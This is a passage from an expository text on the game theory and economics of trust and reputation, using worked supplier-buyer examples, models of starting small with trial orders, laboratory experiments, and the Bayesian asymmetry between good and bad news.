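which is 17 refusals even if μ starts at one in a million.

An opportunist can copy the honest type, so in any equilibrium it earns at least as much as copying would bring. If the five refusals come first, which is the worst case, the supplier's profit still averages at least 9.2 a month when δ is 0.99, close to the 10 that full trust would bring. When δ is 0.9, the guarantee is only 3.4, because the early losses weigh more. Permanent distrust is therefore not an equilibrium for a patient supplier. This holds whatever other types the buyers consider possible, as long as they include one who always delivers.

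This result is about the supplier's profit, not its conduct, since the supplier may find something even more profitable than always delivering. The buyers only have to expect the next batch to be sound, even if they haven't decided that the supplier is honest by character.

The proof works only if buyers learn about batches they refused. When a supplier makes goods to order and nobody orders, buyers learn nothing, so a supplier nobody trusts has no way to earn trust. Levine and Fudenberg note in their abstract that the result needs changing for games of this kind, in which different strategies can look the same to an observer. A free sample would be one way around the problem.

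The bound also depends on each buyer leaving after one deal. A buyer who expects to stay may suspect that the supplier will deliver sound goods only until the buyer starts to rely on them. Good batches cannot refute that suspicion while the buyer holds back. Wolitzky reports a 1997 theorem by Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas about two equally patient players who want exactly the same outcome. Even if each thinks there is a small chance that the other is committed to that outcome, there are equilibria in which both earn almost nothing. So the bound fits a shop with passing customers better than two firms that depend on each other.

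### Why a good name can wear away

When results are unreliable, a reputation can't last forever. Suppose that nine in ten sound batches look good on arrival and that three in ten batches of junk do too. If buyers expect an opportunist to send junk, a batch that looks bad lowers their confidence that the supplier is honest from 50 per cent to 12.5 per cent, but only from 99 per cent to about 93, and from 99.9 per cent to 99.3. A supplier with an excellent name can cheat now and then with almost no harm to its reputation, because buyers will blame the carrier.

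Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that an opportunist always gives in to the temptation to cheat when buyers can't tell cheating from damage by the carrier. Each act of cheating does little harm to the supplier's reputation, but the bad batches add up, and buyers eventually work out what kind of supplier they have. If buyers believed that even an opportunist would never cheat, they would blame the carrier for every bad batch, and the opportunist would have no reason to be honest. If buyers could observe cheating perfectly, one offence would expose the supplier, and the fear of exposure could keep an opportunist honest forever.

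This is consistent with the guarantee of high profits. The decline lies far in the future, so a patient supplier's profit, measured from the start, can be close to the full amount, though buyers who arrive late do worse.

Yet old firms do have reputations, and Wolitzky describes two ways theorists have explained this. One is that the supplier may change, for instance when a new owner takes over. Even a small chance of that each month keeps buyers from ever becoming certain about the supplier, so the supplier always has something left to prove. The other is that buyers may have short memories. In a model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz, buyers see only the last few deals, and their trust rises with the time since the supplier last cheated. The supplier behaves well until buyers can no longer see any cheating, then cheats as much as possible and starts again.

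A lasting reputation may depend on customers' doubt for another reason too. Wolitzky's *Lecture 10* (2024) explains Mailath and Samuelson's model, in which competent firms try to distinguish themselves from inept ones. If a firm's competence never changes, a long run of good results makes a competent firm's reputation so secure that it can stop trying. Customers foresee this, so the simple equilibria with high effort disappear. High effort returns if any firm might become inept.

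A firm's incentive to maintain its reputation also depends on the kind of news buyers get. Simon Board and Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn compared markets in which customers learn from breakthroughs with markets in which they learn from breakdowns. When a single success can establish a reputation, firms work hard until they have one and then ease off. When a single failure can ruin it, firms with a good reputation work hardest because they have the most to lose, while those with a poor one may give up. Delivering reliable hinges seems closer to the second case, since buyers don't usually comment on a hinge that holds.

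Some cheating never enters the record. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026) study a seller of used phones whose public score falls when a buyer catches a false description and stays the same when a lie goes undetected. If the seller lies about half of the defective phones and buyers catch one lie in five, the score settles at about 83 per cent rather than 50. The seller gains by managing the score if buyers take it at face value, but not if they know how often lies escape notice and correct for it.

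### Honest people trying to look honest

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a case in which concern for reputation destroys a market. In its example, half of all cars need a tune-up, half need a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Motorists can see the mechanic's past repairs but not whether they were needed.

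In a numerical example, the right repair is worth 10 to the motorist and the wrong one costs 30, and a good mechanic values the customer's gains and losses as their own. Motorists gain 10 on average with a good mechanic and lose 10 with a bad one, so they hire as long as the chance that the mechanic is bad, which starts at 1 per cent, is below one half. A good mechanic replaces the engine half the time and a bad one always does, so each new engine doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. After seven in a row, motorists would stop hiring.

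A good mechanic who has replaced six engines in a row gets a seventh car that needs one. Replacing it means losing all future customers. A tune-up hurts this customer but proves that the mechanic isn't the bad type. If δ is above 0.8, the good mechanic does the tune-up. Motorists can work this out, so after six engines they expect a tune-up whatever is wrong with the car, and they stay away. Replacing a sixth engine therefore also means losing all future customers, so a good mechanic who has replaced five will refuse to replace another. The same reasoning applies at each step back to the first car, so motorists never hire a mechanic, even one who is 99 per cent likely to be good.

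This version assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Without that assumption they may hire occasionally, but Ely and Välimäki show that the good mechanic's profit still shrinks toward nothing as the mechanic becomes more patient. It would help if motorists thought some mechanics always do the right repair regardless of their reputation, but Wolitzky explains that such mechanics have to be far more common than bad ones. Ely and Välimäki also show that a good mechanic can avoid this loss when customers take a long view. A customer with a fleet of taxis can let the mechanic replace seven engines and see how the cars run.

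The hinge supplier doesn't have this problem as long as buyers can tell sound hinges from junk. The problem would arise if the supplier also advised buyers on which metal to choose and was afraid to recommend the expensive one when they needed it.

### Buyers who watch one another

In many markets people can see what their neighbors buy but know little about how a seller has behaved. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (Pei 2020) models buyers who see every earlier buyer's choice but only the seller's last few actions. Even a very patient seller can then do badly, and letting buyers see the last ten actions instead of the last one doesn't help. Pei had in mind markets for malaria drugs, fruit and milk powder in developing countries, where researchers have found that buyers keep expecting poor quality.

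The cause is slow learning. Go back to the supplier who makes a batch each month before anyone orders, and suppose that trade, once a buyer trusts, is worth 10 a month from then on. Making a sound batch that nobody buys costs 6. It is worth doing if it gives the next buyer a reason to trust with probability r, where

10rδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 6.

At δ = 0.9 the supplier will do it if r is about 7 per cent, and at 0.99 if r is only 0.6 per cent. A more patient supplier can therefore be in an equilibrium where buyers respond to good quality less often, and winning one over takes about 165 sound batches on average instead of 15. Meanwhile, later buyers learn very little because they mostly see others staying away. Buyers do eventually trust the supplier, but the delay uses up the profit that their trust would have brought.

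Pei's remedy is for an inspector to check a small share of the goods now on sale and certify the sound ones. Because buyers copy each other, this works even if only today's customer notices the certificate. The certificate must be impossible to forge or to put on bad goods. Publishing only the names of bad products would not be enough, since a product missing from the list may not have been inspected.

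These models all include some supplier who never cheats, and such people may not exist. In *Trust and Betrayals*, Pei (2020) instead lets every seller gain from cheating, some more than others. Buyers know this, but not how much a particular seller gains. Suppose our supplier gains 6 by cheating, but buyers think the gain might be only 2. If the supplier is patient, the best equilibrium yields about 12.4 a deal, compared with 10 if buyers knew the truth. To get there, the supplier sometimes delivers and sometimes cheats, losing a good reputation and then rebuilding it. The seller with the weakest temptation gains nothing from the buyers' uncertainty, even though all the others imitate that seller.

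## Why do careful partners start with small deals?

Because every order so far has been the same size, a buyer with doubts about a new supplier could only take the whole risk or refuse. A real buyer would probably try a small order first. Andreoni and colleagues similarly describe a professor, new in town, who picks a dentist at random and has something minor done before agreeing to major work, and who tries out several babysitters before leaving one in charge for a weekend.

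A small order limits how much a bad supplier can take. It may also reveal that the supplier is bad, but that is less certain, because a cheat may fill a small order honestly to win a large one.

### A trial order, then a full one

Suppose the buyer pays in advance, so only the supplier can cheat, and the two plan exactly two deals. In a deal of size s, where a normal order has size 1, each gains 10s if the supplier delivers. If the supplier cheats, it gains 16s and the buyer loses 8s. An honest supplier always delivers. An opportunist has creditors waiting, so it gives gains from the second deal only 0.15 times the weight of gains from the first.

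If both orders are full-sized, an opportunist gets 16 by cheating at once and 10 + 0.15 × 16 = 12.4 by delivering now and cheating next time. So the opportunist cheats at once and the buyer doesn't order again. If μ is the probability that the supplier is honest, the buyer's average gain is

20μ − 8(1 − μ) = 28μ − 8,

which is positive when μ is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

Now suppose the buyer starts with a trial order of size s and places a full order only if the trial goes well. An opportunist gets 16s by stealing the trial order, and 10s + 2.4 by filling it and stealing the full one. Stealing the trial order is at least as good when 6s ≥ 2.4, which means s ≥ 0.4. With a trial of 0.4, the buyer earns 14 from an honest supplier and loses 3.2 to an opportunist, for an average gain of

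14μ − 3.2(1 − μ) = 17.2μ − 3.2.

This is positive when μ is above 19 per cent, so the trial lets the buyer trade with suppliers it would otherwise turn away.

A smaller trial would put less money at risk, but a trial exposes opportunists only if it is worth stealing. If the trial is a tenth of a normal order, an opportunist gives up 0.6 by filling it and gains the chance to steal a full order, which is worth 2.4 to them today. Every opportunist would therefore pass the trial, and the buyer would learn nothing.

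The table shows the buyer's average gain from each plan.

| Chance that the supplier is honest | Trial of 0.4, then a full order | Two full orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.2 | −2.4 |
| 35% | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 5.4 | 6.0 |

The buyer does better with a trial when μ is below 4/9, the same threshold above which a single prepaid order is worth placing. The thresholds match because the trial shrinks only the first deal, so it helps exactly when that deal alone has a negative expected payoff.

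An honest supplier always loses from the trial, earning 14 instead of 20. At μ = 35 per cent, the buyer gains 1.0 from the trial but suppliers lose 2.1 on average, even counting only honest suppliers' losses. So when μ is between 29 and 44 per cent, a sensible buyer insists on a trial even though it reduces the combined expected earnings of the buyer and honest suppliers.

### Raising the stakes step by step

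Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) gave one of the earliest accounts of why trust should grow with experience. In one model, a lender chooses the size of each loan, and the borrower, who may be a friend or an enemy, either invests the money or defaults. The loans grow over time. Sobel also studied when a person with a good reputation gains by exploiting it. In our example, the opportunist does this when the next order will not be much larger than the present one.

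An opportunist steals an order of size s now, rather than waiting to steal the next one of size s′, if 16s ≥ 10s + 0.15 × 16s′, which means the next order can be at most 2.5 times as large as the present one. The buyer can therefore start with an order far smaller than 0.4 by adding more steps. Six orders of 0.01, 0.025, 0.06, 0.16, 0.39 and 0.98 grow at very nearly this rate. An opportunist has no reason to wait and steals the first, so the buyer loses 0.08. An honest supplier who fills all six earns the buyer about 16. Even if only one supplier in a hundred is honest, the buyer comes out slightly ahead on average.

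*Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), by Joel Watson, models two partners who are unsure of each other. They jointly decide how the stakes will change, and each then chooses whether to cooperate or betray. Watson proved that good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first. In the best equilibria, the stakes generally start small and grow, and bad partners reveal themselves quickly.

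But such a plan works only if the partners stick to it. Once an order of 0.01 has arrived safely, the buyer in our example is sure that the supplier is honest and will want to skip the four remaining small orders and place a full one. An opportunist who foresees this will fill the first order, because stealing it is worth 0.16 and waiting is worth 2.5, so the first order no longer shows whether the supplier is honest. In Watson's 1999 paper on the same problem, bad partners took longer to reveal themselves when partners could renegotiate the plan as they went along.

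Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, studied a boss who sets the level of a worker's responsibility in each period and can change the plan at any time. The worker either cooperates or betrays the boss, which ends the relationship. Workers differ in how much they gain by betrayal, and only the worker knows how much. Hua and Watson look for plans that the boss would never want to speed up or delay. In the units used earlier, where mutual honesty is worth 1 and cheating an honest partner is worth 1 + g, a worker is willing to betray now rather than in the next period as long as the stakes grow by a factor of no more than

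g / ((1 + g)δ).

With g = 0.6 and δ = 0.15, the factor is 2.5, as we found for the supplier. If δ equals g/(1 + g), the same threshold as for grim trigger, the factor is 1, so any growth in the stakes would make the worker want to wait. Above that threshold the worker doesn't need a test, because the future is already worth more than the gain from cheating.

The most tempted workers betray first, and those who remain are less tempted, so the stakes have to grow more slowly. At δ = 0.15, the largest factor by which the stakes can grow falls from 2.5 for a worker with g = 0.6 to about 1.5 for one with g = 0.3. Because some bad workers remain at every stage, the boss doesn't want to jump to the top level after a single success.

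When the periods are very short, only one path passes Hua and Watson's test, and in a special case they can write it down exactly. Suppose the temptations of bad workers are spread evenly over a range, and a betrayal costs the boss as much as a year's profit at the current level. The opening level, as a share of the maximum, is then

q^(1+r),

where q is the probability that the worker is good and r is the yearly interest rate. At 10 per cent interest, the boss starts at about 30 per cent of the maximum if one worker in three is good, and at about 17 per cent if one in five is. The level also takes longer to reach its maximum when good workers are rarer.

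The exact formula depends on these assumptions, but the direction seems reasonable. Hua and Watson expect venture capitalists to invest less at first, and to take longer to bring a firm to the stock market, in industries that outsiders find hard to judge. They cite studies of staged funding that are consistent with this.

### When a cheat can move on to someone else

In these models, a supplier who cheats earns nothing afterward. Suppose instead that the supplier can find a new buyer the next month who doesn't know about the cheating. Ending the relationship is then no punishment, and a supplier who can always start again with a full-size deal will cheat every month, earning 16 a month instead of 10.

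A small beginning can restore the punishment. If every buyer gives a new supplier a first order of size s, a supplier who cheats a regular customer gains 6 now but gets a small order next month in place of a full one. Honesty pays if

δ × 10(1 − s) ≥ 6.

At δ = 0.9, first orders must be no more than a third of the normal size. At δ = 0.6 they would have to shrink to zero, and a supplier less patient than that would have to go through more than one month of poor trade. The trial works because starting again with a new partner is unpleasant, so it doesn't need to reveal who is dishonest.

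*The Formation of Cooperative Relationships* (Kranton, 1996) shows that people can keep cooperating even though they could always find a new partner, provided each new relationship begins with a period in which both sides get less than they could. Kranton calls this early loss a "bond".

But if two traders who have just met are both known to be patient, they could skip the small order and gain nearly 7 each. Every new pair would reason the same way, and if none of them started small, cheating and moving on to a new partner would be profitable again. Kranton found that the temptation to skip the small order disappears if new partners are unsure enough about how much the other values the future.

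Ghosh and Ray (1996) based their theory on that doubt in *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*. Some members of the community they model are short-sighted and always take the immediate gain, so new partners test each other before they cooperate fully. Patient people don't cheat because they would have to go through the testing again with someone else, which means the short-sighted members make cooperation possible for everyone else.

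In our example, a higher δ makes a supplier more afraid of starting again, so first orders can be larger. But if more suppliers are honest, buyers have less reason to insist on a small first order, so suppliers are less afraid of starting again. Ghosh and Ray likewise found that raising the patience of patient people has a very different effect on how far a community can cooperate than raising their number.

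A small first deal therefore serves two purposes, which can require different sizes. A buyer wants the trial to be large enough that an impatient supplier will steal it and be exposed. Buyers as a group want trials to be small enough that starting over with another buyer is a nuisance, so that patient suppliers stay. With the figures used here, no single size works for both, because the trial must be at least 0.4 to expose impatient suppliers and at most a third to keep patient ones from leaving.

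### Gradual exchange without any doubt about character

Partners may also proceed slowly when they fully understand each other's motives. *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (Kuang, Liu and Wei, 2025) models a firm that wants an experienced worker to train a novice, though the expert fears losing work to the novice later. No court can enforce a bargain over how much the expert teaches. The firm would have no reason to pay once the expert had taught everything, and the expert would have no reason to teach if the firm had paid for everything in advance. So they trade a little at a time, and each keeps going because the other still has something to give.

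Under the plan that earns the firm most, however, the expert doesn't start small but first teaches as much as the firm can induce them to teach without pay. After that, each payment makes up for what the expert will lose from the previous lesson, and the lessons continue forever. Kuang and colleagues show that the exchange stays gradual even if both sides are extremely patient, and that the novice never learns everything if they are only moderately patient. They compare this with General Motors' joint venture with a Chinese state-owned carmaker, which began in 1997. The American firm transferred technology over many years while the local government supported it with cheaper land and lower taxes, and it was still withholding some key technologies in 2012.

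Small orders can also test skill instead of honesty. Hua and Watson describe a 2003 model by James Rauch and Joel Watson in which two firms have the same information but can't tell whether they will work well together, and sometimes do best to find out cheaply. The buyer of hinges might place a trial order with a perfectly honest supplier just to see whether the hinges fit.

### Do people choose to start small?

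Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, in *Building rational cooperation on their own*, tested whether people discover for themselves the advantage of starting small. Pairs of students at the University of Wisconsin played the prisoner's dilemma exactly twice and then changed partners. In each round a player could keep some tokens or give the partner three times as many. The stakes of the two rounds added up to 10 tokens, so a pair could play for 4 and then 6, or for 8 and then 2. Both g and ℓ were 0.5 for every split.

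Strict backward induction implies that nobody should cooperate in either round. Andreoni and colleagues assume instead that many people like to cooperate if they are confident enough that their partner will, and that people differ in how much confidence they need. Cooperation in the first round is then evidence that the partner is willing to cooperate, which encourages cooperation in the last round. Moving some of the stakes to the last round makes early cooperation less risky and increases its reward. But if too much is moved, early cooperation carries so little risk that it is weak evidence about the partner, and betrayal in the last round becomes more tempting, so the best split is somewhere in between.

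In five sessions from an earlier study, a computer chose at random how to split the stakes between rounds. In three new sessions, each player proposed a split and the computer used one of the two proposals. The most profitable split was almost the same in both sets of sessions, with 36 per cent of the stakes in the opening round when the computer chose and 34 per cent when the players proposed.

Players did not see this immediately. In the new sessions with twenty games, an average of 36 per cent of players started small in the first six games, while 61 per cent started large, putting more money in the opening round than in the last. In the final six games, 54 per cent started small and 36 per cent started large. In a session with forty games, the share who started small rose from 45 to 64 per cent. These sessions had only 66 players, and many of the differences between groups were not statistically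 significant, but the average split moved steadily toward the profitable one.

In the last ten games of the shorter sessions, pairs who could propose the split earned about 10 per cent more than pairs who had to accept a random one. Some of the difference arose because random splits were often bad. But even at splits fairly close to even, pairs earned about 19 per cent more when a player had proposed the split than when the computer had imposed it. Some of these splits start slightly large, so the 19 per cent doesn't measure the benefit of starting small.

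Andreoni and colleagues suspect that a sensible proposal signals good intentions. When a player proposed one near-even split and the computer used a different near-even split, the player knew that the partner had also proposed something sensible. In the last ten games, these players were about 22 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the opening round than players who saw their own proposal used. The difference was marginally significant and did not appear over all twenty games. If the effect is real, a supplier who suggests a modest first order may gain more trust than one who reluctantly accepts one.

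### When caution costs more than it saves

An experiment by Kartal and colleagues was designed to measure what people lose by being cautious. They divided 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz into senders, who decided how much to trust, and receivers, who could return that trust or keep the money. In the gradual game, senders chose between no, low, medium and high trust in every round. In the all-or-nothing game, they could choose only no trust or high trust. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another round with the same partner.

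The payoffs made trust risky. If the sender trusted fully, the receiver earned 42 by returning the trust and 80 by keeping everything. Without trust, the receiver got 15. Receivers' payoffs also shrank by a third each round, which brought their effective δ to 0.5. A receiver who cared only about money would therefore do better by cheating at once and never being trusted again (80 + 15 = 95) than by returning trust forever (84). The experimenters also told everyone that one receiver in eight was a computer that always returned trust.

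In the gradual games, between 53.5 and 68.5 per cent of senders began a match with low trust. Many receivers cooperated for a while. With the basic payoffs, 59 per cent of the human receivers reciprocated low trust in the first round, but only 24 per cent reciprocated high trust. Some said afterwards that they had imitated the honest computer, hoping the sender would trust them more later, as the opportunist in our example does when the trial is too small.

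Kartal and colleagues measured efficiency on a scale where 0 means nobody trusts and 1 means full trust that is always returned. They ran four versions of each game. The second column of the next table shows how many of the human receivers had to be honest for full trust to be worth the risk in the all-or-nothing game.

| Version | Honest receivers needed | Efficiency, gradual game | Efficiency, all-or-nothing game |
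| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic payoffs | 4% | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Larger loss if cheated | 15% | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Smaller gain from trust | 24% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Smaller gain, and three receivers in eight always cheat | 42% | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Only the differences in the top and bottom rows were statistically significant. In the bottom row, full trust was a poor bet because three computers always kept the money. When senders could not start small, about 61 per cent of them never trusted in the first two rounds, and hardly any trade took place. When they could start small, more than two thirds did, and some pairs went on to cooperate.

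With the basic payoffs, trusting was worthwhile if senders thought just 16 per cent of receivers were honest, and honest receivers played by the computer already made up 12.5 per cent. In the all-or-nothing game, about two thirds of senders trusted fully from the start, and enough receivers proved trustworthy to justify it. In the gradual game, two thirds began with low trust. A match lasted only four rounds on average, so a round or two of testing used up much of it.

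Caution was the right choice for each sender, but it came mainly at the receivers' expense. In the gradual games, the testing strategies recommended in theory earned senders the most, and trusting fully until cheated earned them the least of the common strategies. Receivers earned significantly more in the all-or-nothing version of the top two games. This is the middle zone of the two-order example, where the buyer gains by holding back but honest suppliers lose more.

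Caution may also change how the other side behaves. Receivers returned full trust more often when it was the only kind of trust available. Kartal and colleagues suggest that receivers may take constant testing as a sign that cheating is normal and that nobody expects decency from them, or that testing may just make senders' and receivers' incentives easier to see. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but either would help explain why senders gained so little from the freedom to start small. They were significantly better off with it only in the bottom row, and even there they did no better on average than if they had never trusted anyone.

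Microcredit lenders in poor countries usually begin with very small loans and increase them as borrowers repay. That protects the lender, but the first loan may be too small to help the borrower, and a charity that cares about its borrowers has more reason to worry about this than a bank. Kartal and colleagues know of no field study showing that such steep increases are best. Where most borrowers would repay anyway, larger first loans might do enough good to justify the extra defaults.

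### Why good relationships sometimes begin generously

Kartal and colleagues describe an experiment by Martin Brown, Armin Falk and Ernst Fehr (2004) whose results run against the advice to start small. Employers offered wages, and workers then chose how hard to work, for a known number of rounds. The pairs that built successful long relationships had high wages and high effort from the beginning, and what the two sides did at the start mattered for how well the relationship worked later.

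The result shows that slow growth isn't necessary for trust, but other employers might not have had the same success by paying more on the first day. Generous employers may have been luckier in the workers they found, or better at keeping good ones, and pairs that started badly had less chance to last.

The known end is probably part of the reason. In the earlier example of ten prepaid deals, an opportunist delivered for certain in the first six and became steadily less reliable as the last one approached. A buyer who started small would trade least when the supplier was most reliable and have the most at risk near the end. If the relationship has no fixed end, a month's trial doesn't bring the last deal any closer, and the partners have unlimited time to benefit from the trust they build.

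Yet the Wisconsin students also knew which round was the last, and starting small helped them because their partners were different. In the ten-deal example, an opportunist always cheats in the last deal, and the buyer relies on the opportunist's fear of losing later business. In Wisconsin, many players were willing to cooperate in the last round with someone they had reason to trust, so a small opening round helped them find each other. A small trial also worked in our two-deal example, because the opportunist was too short of money to wait for the larger order.

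If a full first order is a good bet by itself, a buyer who starts with a small one wastes part of the trade. If it isn't, a small trial order can help, provided it is large enough to tempt the kind of cheat the buyer is worried about. A patient cheat will pass almost any trial, so against that kind the buyer must rely on the value of future business. If the buyer plans to close the workshop in ten months, spending the first three on trial orders uses up the months when a supplier has the best reasons to deliver.

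## Why can one breach undo a long record, and can trust be repaired?

Once a supplier has passed the trial, the buyer can judge it by its record. Good batches improve that record slowly, and one bad batch can wipe out much of the improvement. In the simplest version of the theory, honest suppliers never send junk, so one batch of it permanently identifies a supplier as an opportunist. Honest suppliers do make mistakes, but most of the pattern of slow gains and sudden losses remains when the theory allows for them.

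### Why a failure moves belief further than a success

Suppose honest suppliers send a bad batch 5 per cent of the time, because packers and carriers make mistakes, and opportunists send one 20 per cent of the time. The buyer thinks the supplier is equally likely to be either. If 1,000 such suppliers each send one batch, the 500 honest ones send 475 sound batches and 25 bad ones, and the 500 opportunists send 400 sound batches and 100 bad ones. Honest suppliers send 475 of the 875 sound batches, or 54 per cent, and 25 of the 125 bad ones, or 20 per cent. A sound batch therefore raises the buyer's belief that the supplier is honest from 50 to 54 per cent, and a bad batch cuts it to 20 per cent.

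The fall is seven times as large as the rise, and we could have worked this out from the buyer's forecast alone. Before a batch arrives, the buyer can't expect to think better of the supplier afterward, on average, because a buyer who expected that should think better of the supplier already. The possible changes in belief, weighted by their probabilities, must therefore cancel out. If G is the chance of a sound batch, then

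G × (rise after a sound batch) = (1 − G) × (fall after a bad batch),

so the fall is G/(1 − G) times the rise. Here G is 0.875, and 0.875/0.125 is 7. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected change is always zero a martingale, and beliefs that follow Bayes' rule always have this property. The less likely outcome moves belief further because it is more of a surprise.

The number of sound batches that make up for a bad one is easier to work out from the odds that the supplier is honest. A sound batch multiplies these odds by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, and a bad batch multiplies them by 0.05/0.20, or one quarter. Eight sound batches multiply the odds by 3.95, almost enough to cancel one bad batch. The table gives the number of sound batches needed to offset one failure for other kinds of suppliers.

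| How often honest types fail | Opportunists deliver 50% of the time | 80% of the time | 95% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3.6 | 8.1 | Batches reveal nothing |
| 1% | 5.7 | 14 | 39 |
| 0.1% | 9.0 | 24 | 78 |

Trust is slowest to build where opportunists imitate honest types most closely. One failure doesn't always undo a long record. After 30 sound batches, a buyer who began at 50 per cent is 99.4 per cent sure that the supplier in our example is honest. A bad batch then lowers this to 97.7 per cent, which cancels the benefit of eight of the 30 batches. Over time the evidence also separates the two types. If a supplier has one failure in twenty deliveries, as one would expect from an honest type, such a buyer is 87 per cent sure that the supplier is honest. With four failures, the figure is 6 per cent.

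A breach does much more damage to trust if honest people hardly ever commit it. Suppose an honest supplier would forge a test certificate once in a thousand deliveries and an opportunist once in five, and the buyer at first thinks the supplier is equally likely to be either. After ten clean deliveries, the buyer is 90 per cent sure the supplier is honest, and one forgery cuts that to 4 per cent. Even after 30 clean deliveries, a forgery would cut the buyer's confidence to 80 per cent.

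### Losing a reputation and losing the order

A buyer can become much less confident that a supplier is honest and still keep ordering. In the first example, a bad batch cuts the chance that the supplier is honest from 50 to 20 per cent, but the chance that the next batch is sound falls only from 87.5 to 83 per cent, because opportunists usually deliver sound batches too. A buyer who gains 10 from a sound prepaid batch and loses 8 on a bad one needs only a 44 per cent chance of a sound batch to break even, and so will order again.

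Now suppose the hinges are for fire doors, and a bad batch costs the buyer 70. The buyer needs the chance of a good batch to be at least 70/80, or 87.5 per cent, and so was only just willing to order. After one failure, another order would lose 3.6 on average, so the buyer stops. One breach is therefore most likely to end a relationship when the buyer has a lot at stake and little margin for doubt.

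### When good conduct counts for more

The same formula implies that when buyers expect failure, a success changes their belief more than a failure does. Suppose the buyer wants a casting in a new alloy that even an honest, careful foundry spoils four times in ten. An opportunist cuts corners and succeeds one time in ten. If the buyer thinks the two types equally likely, the chance of a good casting is 35 per cent. A good casting raises the belief that the foundry is honest from 50 to 86 per cent, and a bad one lowers it only to 31, so after one good casting and two bad ones the buyer still thinks the foundry is more likely honest than not.

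A buyer who has to pay in advance wouldn't often be in this position, because people don't usually pay for things they expect to fail. Pei turns this into a limit on how quickly a seller can gain trust. If a buyer gains b from honest delivery and loses c when cheated, the buyer orders only when the chance of honesty is at least c/(b + c). Whenever an order takes place, then,

(rise after honesty) / (fall after cheating) ≤ b/c.

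With a gain of 10 and a loss of 8, honesty can raise belief by up to 1.25 times as much as cheating lowers it, so the buyer's willingness to order does not by itself make trust slow to build. If the loss is 20, the rise can be at most half the fall, and if the loss is 70, at most one seventh. The limit makes bad conduct count for more only when the buyer risks more than they stand to gain. (The foundry's customer would pay in advance only if a spoiled casting cost less than about 5.4.)

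In the equilibria that Pei constructs, the seller uses all of this allowance. Even the least tempted seller cheats sometimes, so cheating doesn't prove that a seller is one of the worse types. With our payoffs, a good delivery might raise the buyer's belief from 50 to 51.1 per cent, and cheating once might lower it to 49.1. Keeping both steps small lets a patient seller cheat more often in the long run without using up the buyers' trust. Over most of this phase, the seller's reputation depends only on how many times the seller has delivered and cheated, not on the order.

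Pei argues that gradual change in reputation fits online markets better than collapse after one offence, citing studies in which one recent bad rating hardly affected a seller with many good ones.

### Models that build the asymmetry in

Some modellers assume the asymmetry instead of deriving it. In *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition*, Pant and Yu (2025) model organizations that cooperate and compete at the same time. Trust rises at a rate of about 0.10 after cooperation and falls at a rate of about 0.30 after a violation. They ran the model with 78,125 combinations of settings and report that violations had a median effect three times as large as cooperation. The simulations aren't evidence for this ratio, because the model's starting rates already had roughly the same one. The model also reproduced 49 of 60 features of the alliance between the carmakers Renault and Nissan, but fitting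 one alliance's history doesn't explain why trust would follow such a rule.

Pant and Yu justify the assumption partly by saying that standard Bayesian models give good and bad evidence equal and opposite effects. This is true of how the models count evidence, but not of the estimate they produce. For example, a system that has recorded seven successes and one failure might estimate reliability as 7/8. Another success would raise the estimate to 8/9, a gain of 1.4 percentage points, while another failure would lower it to 7/9, a loss of 9.7 points, which is again seven times as large.

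Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman (2025), in *The Trust-Building Game*, use a simpler rule. Trust is a number between 0 and 1, and after each action it moves a fixed fraction of the way toward 1 if the action was good or toward 0 if it wasn't. They stress that this rule isn't derived from Bayes' rule and that the other party has no hidden type. It still produces the asymmetry whenever trust is above one half, because trust then has further to fall than to rise. If trust is 0.875 and the fraction is a tenth, a good action adds 0.0125 and a bad one subtracts 0.0875.

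A fixed rule ignores why something went wrong. It would lower the buyer's trust by the same amount whether the carrier lost a parcel or the supplier stole the payment. A buyer who thinks in terms of types asks how often an honest supplier would have the same result, and the answer greatly affects whether trust can recover.

### Do people react more strongly than the arithmetic implies?

Before most of these models existed, Slovic (1993) studied the asymmetry in public opinion about the management of hazards such as nuclear power, in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*. Slovic found that bad events affected the trust people reported much more than good events did, and called this the asymmetry principle, meaning that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. Slovic attributed conflicts over risk to the way democratic politics, amplified by technological and social change, destroys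 trust, rather than to public ignorance.

It is hard to tell from such surveys whether people overreact to bad news. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and also found that bad events affected trust more than good ones. But most of the public already opposed the food, so bad news may have counted for more because it agreed with what people thought. In our example, by contrast, a buyer who expects the worst should learn more from good news. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys on nuclear power and the food supply that covered both good and bad news and people's prior trust in the industry. Existing trust tended to persist despite new information, which suggests that the asymmetry between good and bad news has limits.

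Annabelle Roberts of the University of Texas, with Emma Levine and Jane Risen of the University of Chicago, ran 21 studies with nearly 12,000 people. According to McCombs School of Business' *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust*, ten of these were online games in which people exchanged money with one partner and then decided whether to trust another. In the rest, people read about situations such as telling a co-worker a secret and learning whether it was kept, then rated how likely they would be to trust someone else. A bad experience increased distrust about twice as much as a good one increased trust, and the effect was strongest for people who had chosen to trust and lost out.

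The arithmetic predicts exactly this ratio if people expected their partners to be trustworthy two times in three. But they may well have expected less. Players in the trust games of Dunning and colleagues put the chance at only about half, which would make a bad experience count roughly as much as a good one. Unless participants in the newer studies were much more optimistic, something besides belief must have added to their distrust. The comparison is rough, since willingness to trust is not the same as a probability.

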